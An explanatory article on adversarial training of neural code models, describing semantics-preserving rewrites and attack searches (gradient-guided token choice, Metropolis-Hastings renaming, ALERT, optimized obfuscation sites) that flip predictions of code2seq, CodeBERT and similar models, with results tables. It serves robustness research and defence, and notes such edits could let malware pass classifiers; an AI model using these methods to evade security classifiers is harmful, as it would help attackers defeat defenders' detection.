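# Adversarial training of neural code models against worst-case program transformations

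## What does it mean to train a code model against worst-case rewrites?

A code model is a neural network that predicts something about source code, such as a name for a method or whether the code contains a bug. Adversarial training aims to keep these predictions correct when someone rewrites a program without changing what it does. For each training program, an algorithm searches for the permitted rewrite on which the current network does worst. The network then trains on that rewrite, with the original answer as the target.

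Adversarial training is meant to correct a weakness in code models, which can change their predictions after an edit that doesn't affect what a program returns. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a short Java method that loops over a list and returns the position of a given object, or −1 if the object is absent. code2seq, a widely studied model for naming methods, correctly predicted `indexOfTarget`. After two logging statements were added, one printing "Begin search" at the top and one printing "Found" just before the method returns, the prediction changed to `search`. The new name is plausible and probably came from the printed string, but the method still returns the same value, so a developer using the tool to navigate an unfamiliar code base would get two descriptions of the same thing. In a malware classifier,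 the same weakness is a security hole, because attackers have a reason to look for an edit that leaves a malicious file working but makes it pass as safe.

Edits that nobody chose for their effect can also cause wrong predictions. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, renamed one parameter of a Java comparison method from `other` to `var0`, a name found in more than 75,000 Java classes on GitHub. The prediction changed from `compareTo` to `getCount`. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, chose wrong predictions in advance and searched for edits that would produce them. They started from a sorting routine that code2vec, the predecessor of code2seq, labelled `sort` with 98.54% probability. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, with 99.97% probability. Adding one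 unused declaration, `int upperhexdigits;`, to the original code instead changed it to `escape`, with 100% probability.

### How the models take in a program

The effect of an edit depends partly on the form in which the network receives the program. The simplest form is text, which a token-sequence model splits into tokens (names, keywords, punctuation marks) and processes in order. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sequence once in each direction while keeping a running state. Token-sequence models usually split compound names too, so that `ArrayList` becomes "array" and "list".

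code2vec and code2seq start from the syntax tree, the structure that a parser builds from the text. Its leaves hold names and constants, and its inner nodes stand for constructs such as loops, assignments and method calls. A path runs from one leaf up through inner nodes and down to another leaf. The statement `flag = true`, an example in *On the Impact of Multiple Source Code Representations on Software Engineering Tasks* (2021), has the same path as `a = b`, because the two differ only in what stands at the leaves.

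*code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) represents a method as an unordered bag of such paths, each stored with the two leaf values at its ends. The network maps every path and leaf value to an embedding, a learned vector of numbers. It scores each combination of a path and its leaf values for relevance and takes a weighted average. It uses the resulting vector to select a name from a fixed list, which held about 200,000 names in the version that Yefet and colleagues attacked. *code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) also uses paths, but an LSTM encodes each one node by node, and each name at a leaf is represented by the sum of the embeddings of its parts. A decoder then produces the method name one word at a time. The network receives a random sample of 200 paths per method, redrawn in every training iteration.

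Graph neural networks keep the whole tree and add connections to it. In *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017) linked each token to the next one, and each use of a variable to the places where the program could have last read or written it. They also linked each assigned variable to the variables on the right-hand side of the assignment. Each node has a vector. In each round, a node passes a message based on its vector along its edges, and updates the vector using the messages it receives. Allamanis and colleagues ran eight rounds, on graphs that averaged 2,228 nodes, before using the vectors to make a prediction.

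CodeBERT-style models again take plain tokens as input, but they have far more prior training. CodeBERT, released in 2020, is a transformer, a network in which each token's representation can draw directly on every other token. It is pre-trained on a large collection of functions and their documentation in several programming languages, mainly by recovering tokens that have been hidden or replaced. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller labelled dataset for one task.

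Renaming a variable changes only leaf values in the syntax tree and leaves every path intact, as Rabin and colleagues note, whereas turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop removes some inner nodes and inserts others. Renaming can still change the network's input in several places, because a variable usually occurs several times in a method and the new name appears at each occurrence.

### What the models predict

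Most of the early robustness work uses method naming, in which a model predicts a method's name from its body. The task is practical because every method in an open-source project already has a name chosen by a programmer, which serves as the correct answer. Alon and colleagues add in the code2seq paper that names in open-source Java projects tend to be succinct and precise, and that a method body is often a complete logical unit. Their model predicts each name as a sequence of words, so `setMaxConnectionsPerServer` becomes "set max connections per server".

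Type prediction is the task of inferring the type of a value in a program, such as a number or a string, in languages where programmers need not declare it. Bielik and Vechev (2020) studied it for JavaScript and TypeScript in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*. Each program requires many predictions, with 139,915 across their 1,000 training programs, so an edit in one place can disturb predictions throughout the file. In an illustration from the paper, renaming a parameter from `hex` to `color` causes the model to mispredict the types of both the parameter and a `substring` call on it.

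A defect-detection model takes a function and predicts whether it is faulty. In the related variable-misuse task of Allamanis and colleagues, the model receives a program with one variable blanked out and must choose the right one from all the variables that would compile there. Their network found a real mistake of this kind in RavenDB, an open-source C# project, where a test checked the variable `clazz` twice instead of checking `clazz` and `first`. Yefet and colleagues showed that such a detector can be fragile. When they renamed a local variable in a different method to the meaningless string `scsqbhj`, the network filled the blank with `SourceType` instead of the correct `DestinationType`. Both fields have the same type, so the buggy code would still compile.

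### Which rewrites the adversary may use

A semantics-preserving transformation changes a program's text but not its behaviour. Every program has infinitely many equivalents, so researchers choose a list of transformations in advance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues implemented eight for Java and Python. The table gives a Java example of each.

| Transformation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | `int i = 0;` | `int row = 0;` |
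| Rename a parameter | `int find(Object target)` | `int find(Object node)` |
| Rename a field | `return this.elements;` | `return this.buffer;` |
| Add dead code | (nothing) | `if (false) { int temp = 0; }` |
| Insert a print statement | (nothing) | `System.out.println("done");` |
| Wrap the body in try/catch | `run();` | `try { run(); } catch (Exception e) { throw e; }` |
| Unroll a `while` loop once | `while (c) { step(); }` | `if (c) { step(); while (c) { step(); } }` |
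| Replace a boolean literal | `return true;` | `return ("x" == "x");` |

All of these transformations except loop unrolling leave a hole for the new variable's name, the text of the printed string, or the name of the caught exception. A transformed program with such a hole is called a program sketch, and the adversary completes it by choosing the missing name or text. Much of the adversary's power comes from this choice. Adding an unused variable called `temp` may not change the model's prediction, but adding one called `upperhexdigits` made the model predict the name `escape` for a sorting routine.

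Other groups used different lists of rewrites. Rabin and colleagues swapped neighbouring statements that do not depend on each other, replaced `switch` statements with `if` statements, and inverted boolean variables while adjusting every later use to match. Bielik and Vechev included changes that no programmer would make by hand, such as replacing an expression `x` with `[x, 5][0]`, which builds a two-element array and immediately takes the first element. The choice of list matters because a model trained against one set of rewrites is not guaranteed to withstand rewrites outside it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest starting with the language's standard refactorings. Some rewrites in these lists may not preserve behaviour, since adding a print statement, for example, can change a program's output.

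Preserving behaviour is also stricter than some tasks require. Training requires only that the correct answer stay the same, and Bielik and Vechev call a rewrite with this property label-preserving. If the task is to predict types, replacing the number 2 with 7 changes what the program computes but not the correct answer, since both are numbers. The same goes for replacing the string "get" with "load" or adding a parameter to a function. They define semantics-preserving changes as the narrower class that keeps both the label and the behaviour the same, and they let their adversary use the wider class of label-preserving changes.

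Which rewrites qualify depends on the task. Replacing 2 with 7 is harmless for type prediction, but in defect detection it could push an array index out of bounds and create a defect that the model should report. Renaming a variable always preserves behaviour, but it changes the correct answer if the task is to predict that variable's name. If a rewrite may change the label, training requires a way to compute the new one, such as static analysis or running the program. Bielik and Vechev note that this typically takes a lot of computation, and they prefer label-preserving changes where they exist.

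### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,L(w,x,y)\,\big]$$

The symbol *w* stands for the network's weights, which training adjusts. *x* is a program and *y* is the correct answer for it, such as the method name the programmer chose. 𝒟 is the distribution that programs and answers come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it, in practice the average over a training set. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 20% gives a loss of about 1.6.

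Adversarial training puts a second optimization inside the first:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)} L(w,z,y)\Big]$$

*U(x)* is the perturbation set, which contains every rewritten version *z* of *x* that the adversary may produce. With the weights held fixed, the inner maximization finds the rewrite with the highest loss. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these highest losses. The two steps have to alternate because changing the weights may make a different rewrite the worst one. The formula uses the same answer *y* for *x* and all its rewrites, so the rewrites must preserve the label. If a rewrite changed the correct answer, the formula would train the network to give the wrong one.

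For programs, Ramakrishnan and colleagues built the perturbation set out of sequences of transformations. Let 𝒯 be the list of permitted transformations, and let *q* be a sequence of them. Then *q(x)* is the program that results from applying them to *x* one after another. A *k*-adversary solves

$$\max_{q\in Q^{\le k}} L(w,q(x),y)$$

where *Q* with the superscript ≤ *k* is the set of all sequences of at most *k* transformations from 𝒯. A 1-adversary can rename a parameter or wrap the method in a try/catch block, and a 2-adversary can do both. (In the experiments the sequences have exactly *k* steps.) A model is *k*-robust to the extent that such an adversary fails to change its predictions.

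These formulas leave implicit a function *R* that converts a program into the network's input format. The transformations operate on syntax trees, while the network receives tokens or sampled paths, so the loss actually applies to *R(q(x))*. Every candidate rewrite therefore requires a round trip through external program-analysis tools, and much of the engineering in this field exists to avoid it.

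Eight transformations give eight sequences of length one and 32,768 of length five, not counting the different ways to fill the holes in each. Nobody computes the exact maximum over a set that large, so training uses the worst rewrite that a search procedure finds. If the true maximum were small for a program, no permitted rewrite of it could fool the network, but a small value from a search doesn't guarantee this because a stronger search might find a worse rewrite.

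### How this differs from adding random rewrites

Data augmentation is an alternative that takes less compute. It adds randomly transformed programs to the training data without searching for the worst one. Suppose a program has three permitted renamings, whose losses under the current weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.6. With cross-entropy, these losses correspond to probabilities of 82%, 74% and 20% on the correct name. Augmentation draws renamings at random, so over many draws it minimizes their average loss, which is currently 0.7. Adversarial training uses only the renaming with loss 1.6 for this step.

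A second set of weights gives losses of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. These weights are worse for augmentation, because the average loss rises slightly, to 0.73, but better for adversarial training, because the maximum loss falls by half. In this made-up case, they also lower the probability of the correct name under the easiest renaming from 82% to about 50%. Real networks don't necessarily involve this trade-off, because training may find weights that lower all three losses together.

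The two methods differ more as the perturbation set grows. With 100 renamings, of which 99 have a loss of 0.2 and one has a loss of 1.6, the average is 0.214. A network can have a low average loss and still do badly on that one renaming, which a random draw picks only once in a hundred tries but a competent attacker would choose immediately.

The worst case is clearly the right target when someone is trying to defeat the model, as with a malware classifier. The argument is weaker for a naming tool in an editor, because programmers do not choose variable names to defeat it. Bielik and Vechev propose, as future work, optimizing for the changes developers commonly make, especially where robustness to every change is out of reach. The usual defense of worst-case training is that a strong adversary also covers the milder cases. This is true if the adversary finds the exact maximum, since no other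 rewrite in the set can have a higher loss, but it is only an expectation if the maximum is approximate.

### From images to programs

The min-max formulation came to code from image recognition. Researchers had known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier fail, and they went on to develop a series of attacks and defences, but each defence typically targeted particular attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed starting from the guarantee they wanted. They specified the set of changes a network should withstand and trained it against the worst change in that set. Their set contained every alteration that moves each pixel value by no more than a fixed small amount. Min-max formulas have a long history in robust optimization, which they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald. In this formulation,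 existing attacks are different ways of solving the inner problem of finding the worst change, and adversarial training is a way of solving the outer problem of finding network parameters that minimize the loss under that change.

Mądry and colleagues also found experimentally that the inner problem is more tractable than the loss's many separate peaks would suggest. They started a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the peaks it reached had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. A search from a few starting points could therefore approximate the true maximum reasonably well, at least against attackers who also rely on gradients.

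Little of this carries over directly to programs. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a name such as `array` can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, and the derivative of the loss with respect to a discrete token is zero almost everywhere. Arbitrary changes to the text usually produce code that doesn't compile. Anyone who compares the two versions can also see every edit, however small. Code papers therefore limit the number and kind of edits, rather than keeping the changed input within a small distance of the original as image attacks do. Yefet and colleagues, for instance, allowed a single renaming or a single added declaration.

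The first papers on code measured the problem before trying to fix it. In 2019, Ke Wang and Mihai Christodorescu showed that standard transformations and refactorings lower the accuracy of deep models of code, but they proposed no defence. Later that year, Yefet and colleagues introduced a gradient-guided attack that works around the problem of discrete tokens, and a revised version of their paper compares several defences, including adversarial training. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted the objective of Mądry and colleagues to sequences of program transformations, in what they describe as the first adversarial training method for neural models of code. At about the same time, Bielik and Vechev, working on type prediction, combined adversarial training with letting the model abstain when unsure and removing parts of the program irrelevant to the prediction from its input.

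### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test programs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right when an adversary first attacks every test program. The attack success rate considers only the programs that the model got right before the attack, and gives the share of them that the attack turns into errors. Suppose a model answers correctly on 800 of 1,000 test programs and an attack flips 600 of those. Its clean accuracy is 80%, the attack success rate is 75%, and its robust accuracy is 20%. In general,

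$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

provided that a program the model already got wrong still counts as wrong after the attack. The formula also shows why a low attack success rate means little by itself. A model that gets only 10% of programs right and never changes its mind has an attack success rate of zero.

Method naming needs a finer measure, because a predicted name can be partly right. Researchers compare names word by word, ignoring case and order. Precision is the share of predicted words that occur in the true name, recall is the share of words in the true name that the model predicted, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If the true name is `computeResult`, the prediction `result_compute` scores 100%. The prediction `compute` has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, so its F1 is 67%. Clean F1 and robust F1 are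 this score before and after an attack on the test programs. The score does not count synonyms as matches. In the example with the logging statements, `search` scores zero because it shares no word with `indexOfTarget`, although a human reviewer might well have accepted it.

Papers define "robustness" differently. For Yefet and colleagues, it is the share of initially correct programs that survive an attack. An undefended code2vec had a robustness of 6% under variable renaming when the attacker could aim for any wrong answer, which means that 94% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker had to make the same model predict one particular wrong name, `run`, its robustness was 52%, because a change to any other wrong name counted as a failed attack. Rabin and colleagues avoid the term, since they do not search for damaging rewrites, and report how often a prediction changes at all, including from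 a wrong answer to a right one. Bielik and Vechev compute robustness over all test samples, including those that the model gets wrong without any attack, and treat an abstention as safe. A model that always abstained would therefore be perfectly robust, so their robustness figures make sense only next to the same model's accuracy.

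## How is the most damaging rewrite found?

Running the network on every permitted rewrite and comparing the losses would solve the inner maximization directly, but there are far too many rewrites to test. If each new name comes from a vocabulary of *V* tokens, a method with *n* parameters has about *Vⁿ* renamings. With three parameters and the 15,000-token vocabulary that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, that makes 3.4 trillion renamings, which would take about a century to test at a thousand per second. Sequences of transformations multiply the number again, because each of the 32,768 sequences of length five can leave up to five holes, each with thousands of possible tokens.

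A token can't change by a small amount as a pixel can, so attacks on code either use the gradient as a rough guide to which tokens to try, or ignore it and judge each candidate by the network's output.

### A proof that the general problem is hard

Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the *k*-adversary's problem is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with input size, with no limit on time. For comparison, they cite a result that finding adversarial examples for image classifiers is NP-complete, and PSPACE contains all of NP.

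The proof translates a known hard problem into an attack on a program. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string letter by letter, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. The hard problem is to decide, given *m* automata, whether there is a string that all of them accept. Dexter Kozen showed in 1977 that this is PSPACE-complete.

The translated program has *m* assignment statements, each storing the current state of one automaton. One transformation takes a letter as its parameter and updates every assignment to the state its automaton enters after reading that letter. A second transformation leaves the program unchanged, which allows for shorter strings. The loss is 1 if every assignment holds an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Each sequence of transformations therefore represents a string, and the adversary can reach a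 loss of 1 exactly when all the automata accept some common string of at most *k* letters.

For example, two automata might read strings of the letter *a*, one accepting odd lengths and the other accepting lengths that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The shortest string that both accept has five letters. An adversary with four steps finds a loss of 0 everywhere, which gives no evidence that a fifth step would succeed.

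The proof relies on very long sequences of transformations. Together, *m* automata with at most *n* states each have up to *nᵐ* combinations of states, and the proof sets *k* = *nᵐ* to cover them all. Ten automata with ten states each would require ten billion transformations, while adversaries in the experiments apply one or five. For a fixed *k*, the number of candidates grows only polynomially with the vocabulary, although it is still too large to enumerate. The proof also uses a made-up loss function rather than a neural network's, and its transformation changes the values that the program assigns, so it does not preserve behaviour in the ordinary sense. The theorem rules out an efficient exact method for all transformations and losses (unless every PSPACE problem has one), but it doesn't show that renaming a variable to fool code2seq is hard.

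### Choosing a token with one gradient step

In practice, Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the search in two. Their algorithm enumerates the sequences of transformations and uses gradients only to choose names and strings. For each sequence, it takes four steps:

1. It applies the transformations to the program, which gives a program sketch with holes.
2. It puts a special placeholder token in each hole.
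3. It runs the network forward and backward once, and uses the gradient to choose a token for each hole.
4. It runs the network on the completed program, and keeps this program if its loss is the highest so far.

The third step comes from Yefet and colleagues, who call their attack DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs). A network normally looks up a token's embedding by its index in the vocabulary, which leaves no useful gradient. They replace the index with a one-hot vector *v*, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary: 1 for the token in use and 0 for all others. Multiplying *v* by the matrix of embeddings gives the same embedding as the lookup, but the loss now has a useful derivative with respect to every entry. The attack keeps the network's weights fixed, moves *v* in the direction that raises the loss, and picks the token with the largest entry:

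$$v' = v + \eta\,\nabla_v L(w,z,y), \qquad r = \arg\max_i v'_i$$

Here *z* is the program, η is the step size and *r* is the chosen token. By the chain rule, entry *i* of the gradient is the dot product *eᵢ · g*, where *eᵢ* is the embedding of token *i*, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that place in the program. One backward pass therefore scores the entire vocabulary. If token *a* is in place now, the estimated loss after replacing it with token *b* is

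$$L + (e_b - e_a)\cdot g$$

A made-up example with a four-token vocabulary shows how this works and how it can fail. Each embedding has two numbers. The variable is currently named `item`, the loss is 0.30, and the gradient with respect to its embedding is *g* = (0.2, 0.5). The last two columns give the true losses for two networks, A and B, that have the same loss and gradient at `item`.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient entry | Estimated loss | True loss, network A | True loss, network B |
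|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `item` | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| `size` | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| `list` | (2, 1) | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| `done` | (−1, 2) | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.60 |

With a step size of 10, the one-hot vector (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3, 5, 9, 8), so the attack picks `list`. With a step size of 1, it would become (1.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8), and the attack would keep `item` because its entry started at 1. For network A, `list` is the most damaging choice. For network B, `list` lowers the probability of the correct answer from 74% to 50%, whereas `done` would have lowered it to 20%.

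The estimate fails for network B because the gradient is the slope of the loss at `item`, and the loss can curve between `item` and `done`, which are some distance apart. The approximation works better for images because a slightly altered pixel stays close to the point where the slope was measured.

A remedy that takes little compute is to run the network on several of the top-scoring tokens, which would find `done` in this example. Yefet and colleagues do this with a breadth-first search. Its width is the number of top tokens tried at each step, and its depth is the number of steps, each of which recomputes the gradient from the current name. They set both to two when attacking code2vec, so the search tried at most six names and took a few seconds at most. Ramakrishnan and colleagues took a single step and tried only the top token. When a hole occurs several times in a program, they average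 the gradient over all the occurrences. They also require different holes to receive different tokens, since giving two variables the same name could change what the program does.

The method also works on units smaller than whole names. The graph networks that Yefet and colleagues attacked build a name's representation from its characters, so the attack takes gradients over characters and can assemble any string, which is how it produced the meaningless name `scsqbhj`.

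### How much the gradient adds

Yefet and colleagues compared their gradient-based attack with random choice, allowing the same number of tries for each. When the goal was any wrong answer, renaming with gradients changed 94% of code2vec's correct predictions, and renaming with random names changed 66%. Adding an unused variable changed 78% when gradients chose its name and 45% when the name was random. The relative gap was wider for networks that fill in a blanked-out variable. The gradient attack changed 42% of a gated graph neural network's correct answers, and altering characters at random changed 4%. For GNN-FiLM, a graph network whose messages depend on both the sending and the receiving node, the figures were 16% and 4%, even though the gradient attack took ten steps instead of three.

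Yefet and colleagues also built a simple counting attack, which picks the variable name that occurs most exclusively under the attacker's target label. It beat the gradient attack for four of ten target labels when renaming a variable, and for two of ten when adding an unused one. It made code2vec predict the wrong name `run` in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the gradient attack. The gradient attack evidently misses some of the worst names even when it searches for a single replacement.

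Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the effect of each transformation separately. Their random adversary fills a hole with a random token, and their gradient adversary uses the single step described above. The table shows how many points of F1 normally trained models lost on a set of Java methods. Before any attack, code2seq scored 41.4 and their token-sequence model scored 37.8.

| Transformation | Token-sequence model, random | Token-sequence model, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
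|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Wrap the body in try/catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Replace a boolean literal | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

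Gradient filling is usually at least twice as damaging as random filling. The relative difference is largest for parameters and local variables, where a random name has almost no effect. The two adversaries are identical for loop unrolling, which has no hole to fill. The three transformations that insert new text with a freely chosen token generally do more damage than renaming. Inserting a print statement lowers code2seq's score by 3.8 points with a random token and by 10.2 points with a token chosen using the gradient.

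The choice of transformation also matters. When the adversary could try all eight transformations and keep the worst for each program, random filling lowered code2seq's F1 by 11.9 points, about 70% of the 16.8-point drop from gradient filling. No single transformation with random filling lowered code2seq's F1 by more than 3.8 points, so different programs are evidently vulnerable to different transformations.

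For sequences of five transformations, Ramakrishnan and colleagues drew ten of the 32,768 possible sequences at random for each program instead of trying them all. To check whether ten were enough, they drew more for one adversarially trained model, which had an F1 of 37.8 on unmodified code. Its F1 under attack was 29.7 with ten sequences, 28.5 with twenty and 27.4 with fifty. They conclude that the attack saturates quickly. Drawing a few more sequences at random does add little, but fifty is only 0.15% of the total, and a search guided by earlier results might find sequences that random draws miss.

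### Sampling rewrites at random

Bielik and Vechev use a simpler search in their work on type prediction. It samples at random and does not build on earlier successes, although they call it greedy. For each program, the algorithm draws a rate from a normal distribution centred on 0.1 and uses it as the probability of changing each place in the program. If a place allows several changes, the algorithm picks one at random. Because the rate varies, some attempts change a few places and others change many. The search repeats until the prediction changes or it reaches a set number of tries.

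The main advantage of random sampling is that it works for any rewrite. A gradient can rank replacements for a token already in the program, but not expressions that might be inserted or ways to restructure a statement. Random sampling also needs only the network's output. Its weakness, as Bielik and Vechev acknowledge, is that it uses no information about which places matter to the prediction. They describe a compromise in which the size of the gradient at each position determines how often the search changes that position, but they did not use this in their experiments. Instead, they made the search easier by removing from the network's input the parts of a program that are irrelevant to a prediction.

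The strength of random sampling depends on the number of tries. Bielik and Vechev tried 20 modifications per sample in each pass of training and 1,300 in evaluation. Suppose one in a hundred random modifications makes a network fail on some program. Twenty tries would find one only 18% of the time, while 1,300 would almost certainly find one. The training adversary is therefore far weaker than the evaluation adversary, though repeated passes over the data partly compensate.

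### Choosing where to edit

The gradient step determines what to write in a hole but not where the hole should be. In their sketches, Ramakrishnan and colleagues rename a randomly chosen variable from the method and add a print statement at either the start or the end, also chosen at random. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) optimize both choices together in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*. They define a "site" as any place where a token can change or a new statement can go, and limit the adversary to *k* sites.

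They describe the attack with two sets of variables. The number *zᵢ* is 1 if the adversary edits site *i* and 0 if it does not, and *uᵢ* is a one-hot vector for the token that would go there. With *P* as the original program, the rewritten program is

$$P' = (1-z)\cdot P + z\cdot u, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k$$

so each site keeps its original token where *zᵢ* = 0 and takes the new one where *zᵢ* = 1. All occurrences of a variable switch together.

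This is another enumeration over zeros and ones, so Srikant and colleagues let the variables take fractional values during the search. A site can be 0.7 selected, and *uᵢ* can split a total weight of 1 among several tokens. The search uses projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking image classifiers. It takes a gradient step, then moves the result to the nearest point that obeys the constraints. For example, if *k* = 1 and a step gives two sites the values 0.9 and 0.7, the projection subtracts 0.3 from each, which leaves 0.6 and 0.4. When the search ends, the algorithm samples a set of sites and tokens, using the fractions as probabilities.

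Updating sites and tokens simultaneously tended to get stuck at poor solutions. Alternating between them, with one held fixed while the other is improved, takes twice as much computation per iteration but needed three iterations instead of ten. Srikant and colleagues also found that the loss is jagged, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. To address this, they use randomized smoothing, averaging the loss over ten slightly shifted copies of the token variables and following the gradient of that average.

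The attacks were tested on methods that a token-sequence model had named entirely correctly, and were scored by the share of words in those names that the model then got wrong. The baseline picks sites at random and fills them using the gradient step of Ramakrishnan and colleagues.

| Attack | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites, gradient-chosen tokens | 19.9% | 37.5% | 22.9% | 33.2% |
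| Alternating optimization | 23.2% | 43.5% | 26.0% | 33.4% |
| Alternating optimization with smoothing | 30.3% | 51.7% | 29.1% | 40.5% |

Smoothing adds at least as much as better site choice in every column, although Srikant and colleagues emphasize the choice of sites. The difference is largest with five sites in Java, where choosing better sites adds 0.2 points and smoothing adds another 7. One of their examples, a Python method called `__call__`, shows the same pattern. The baseline renamed `key` to `save`, and the prediction stayed at `call`. The optimized attack renamed a different variable, `a`, to `copies`, and the prediction still did not change. With smoothing, the attack renamed `a` to `datetime` instead, and the prediction changed to `create`.

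As Srikant and colleagues describe it, the baseline picks a site at random, whereas the full algorithm of Ramakrishnan and colleagues tries all eight transformations and keeps the most damaging one. The improvement over the full algorithm may therefore be smaller than the table shows. Srikant and colleagues also report that entirely random edits changed none of the correct words, even with five sites. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which randomly filled print statements and dead code lowered a similar model's F1 by several points, although the datasets and the selection of methods differ.

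The attack covers six of the eight transformations. Srikant and colleagues left out loop unrolling and try/catch because they saw little effect from them, but try/catch was the most damaging transformation for the token-sequence model in the table of F1 drops above. Training a model with their attack also gave better results than training with the baseline attack.

### Renaming by trial and acceptance

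A gradient attack needs the weights of the network or of a similar substitute. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces an attack that needs only the network's output probabilities. The attack, called the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), is based on the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which draws samples from a probability distribution that is hard to sample directly. MHM uses a distribution that favours programs for which the network gives the correct answer a low probability.

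Each iteration picks a random variable or function name declared in the program, and a random replacement from the vocabulary that the program does not already use. It then runs the network on the renamed program *x′* and accepts the change with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1-p(y\mid x')}{1-p(y\mid x)}\right\}$$

where *p(y | x)* is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer *y* for the current program *x*. If a renaming lowers this probability from 0.90 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.20/0.10 = 2, and the algorithm always accepts. If it raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the ratio is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, and the algorithm accepts half the time. Sometimes accepting a change for the worse lets the search leave a dead end, where no single renaming helps but two in succession might. The rule also becomes more lenient as the attack progresses: a rise from 0.50 to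 0.55 gives a ratio of 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on networks that sort C and C++ programs into 104 classes according to the programming problem they solve. For each network, they attacked 1,000 programs that it had classified correctly. MHM changed the prediction for 71.3% of the programs with an LSTM and 92.1% with ASTNN, a network that reads syntax trees. ASTNN was more vulnerable even though it was more accurate on unmodified code, at 98.2% against 92.9%. In one example, the network misclassified a program after MHM renamed `sushu`, the Chinese word for prime number written in Latin letters, to `maxindex`.

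Zhang and colleagues also ran a genetic attack designed for English text, which swaps words while ignoring the rules of the programming language. It changed the LSTM's prediction for 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of the resulting programs were valid code, so its overall success rate was 10.3%. MHM's programs were all valid because it changes only names, but its main limitation is that it therefore can't add a statement or alter a loop. To train with MHM, Zhang and colleagues generated a batch of adversarial programs in advance and added them to the training data, so the search did not run inside the training loop.

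### Restricting the search to natural names

MHM can choose very odd variable names. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) show a C function in which MHM renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. They argue that a human reviewer would reject such code, and that an attack should use names that fit the context. Their method, ALERT, renamed the same variable to `queue`.

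ALERT gets its candidate names from CodeBERT or from GraphCodeBERT, a related model also pre-trained on how data flows between variables. Both models learned to recover hidden tokens, so ALERT hides the parts of a variable name and collects the model's most likely replacements. It generates 60 candidates for each occurrence of the variable and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the original's.

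ALERT then ranks the variables by importance. It replaces each occurrence of a variable, one at a time, with an "unknown" token, records how far the probability of the correct answer falls, and adds up the falls. If hiding one occurrence lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.65 and hiding another lowers it from 0.80 to 0.75, the variable's score is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. ALERT goes through the variables from the highest score to the lowest and tries every candidate name for each. It stops if the prediction changes. Otherwise, it keeps the name that lowers the probability most and moves on to the next variable.

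This greedy search never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss names that work only in combination. If the search fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm. Each member of the population is a list of renamings, and the initial population contains the best single renamings from the greedy search. The algorithm repeatedly combines parts of two lists or changes one name at random, and keeps the lists that lower the probability most.

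Yang and colleagues compared ALERT with a version of MHM that draws from the same natural names. The table gives attack success rates.

| Task | CodeBERT: MHM | CodeBERT: ALERT | GraphCodeBERT: MHM | GraphCodeBERT: ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 35.7% | 53.6% | 55.2% | 77.0% |
| Recognizing equivalent code | 20.1% | 27.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Identifying the author | 19.3% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 61.5% |

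ALERT also ran the network about half as often as MHM did. The greedy stage alone needed 83% fewer runs and still beat MHM on all three tasks for both models, so the genetic algorithm adds some strength but requires many more runs.
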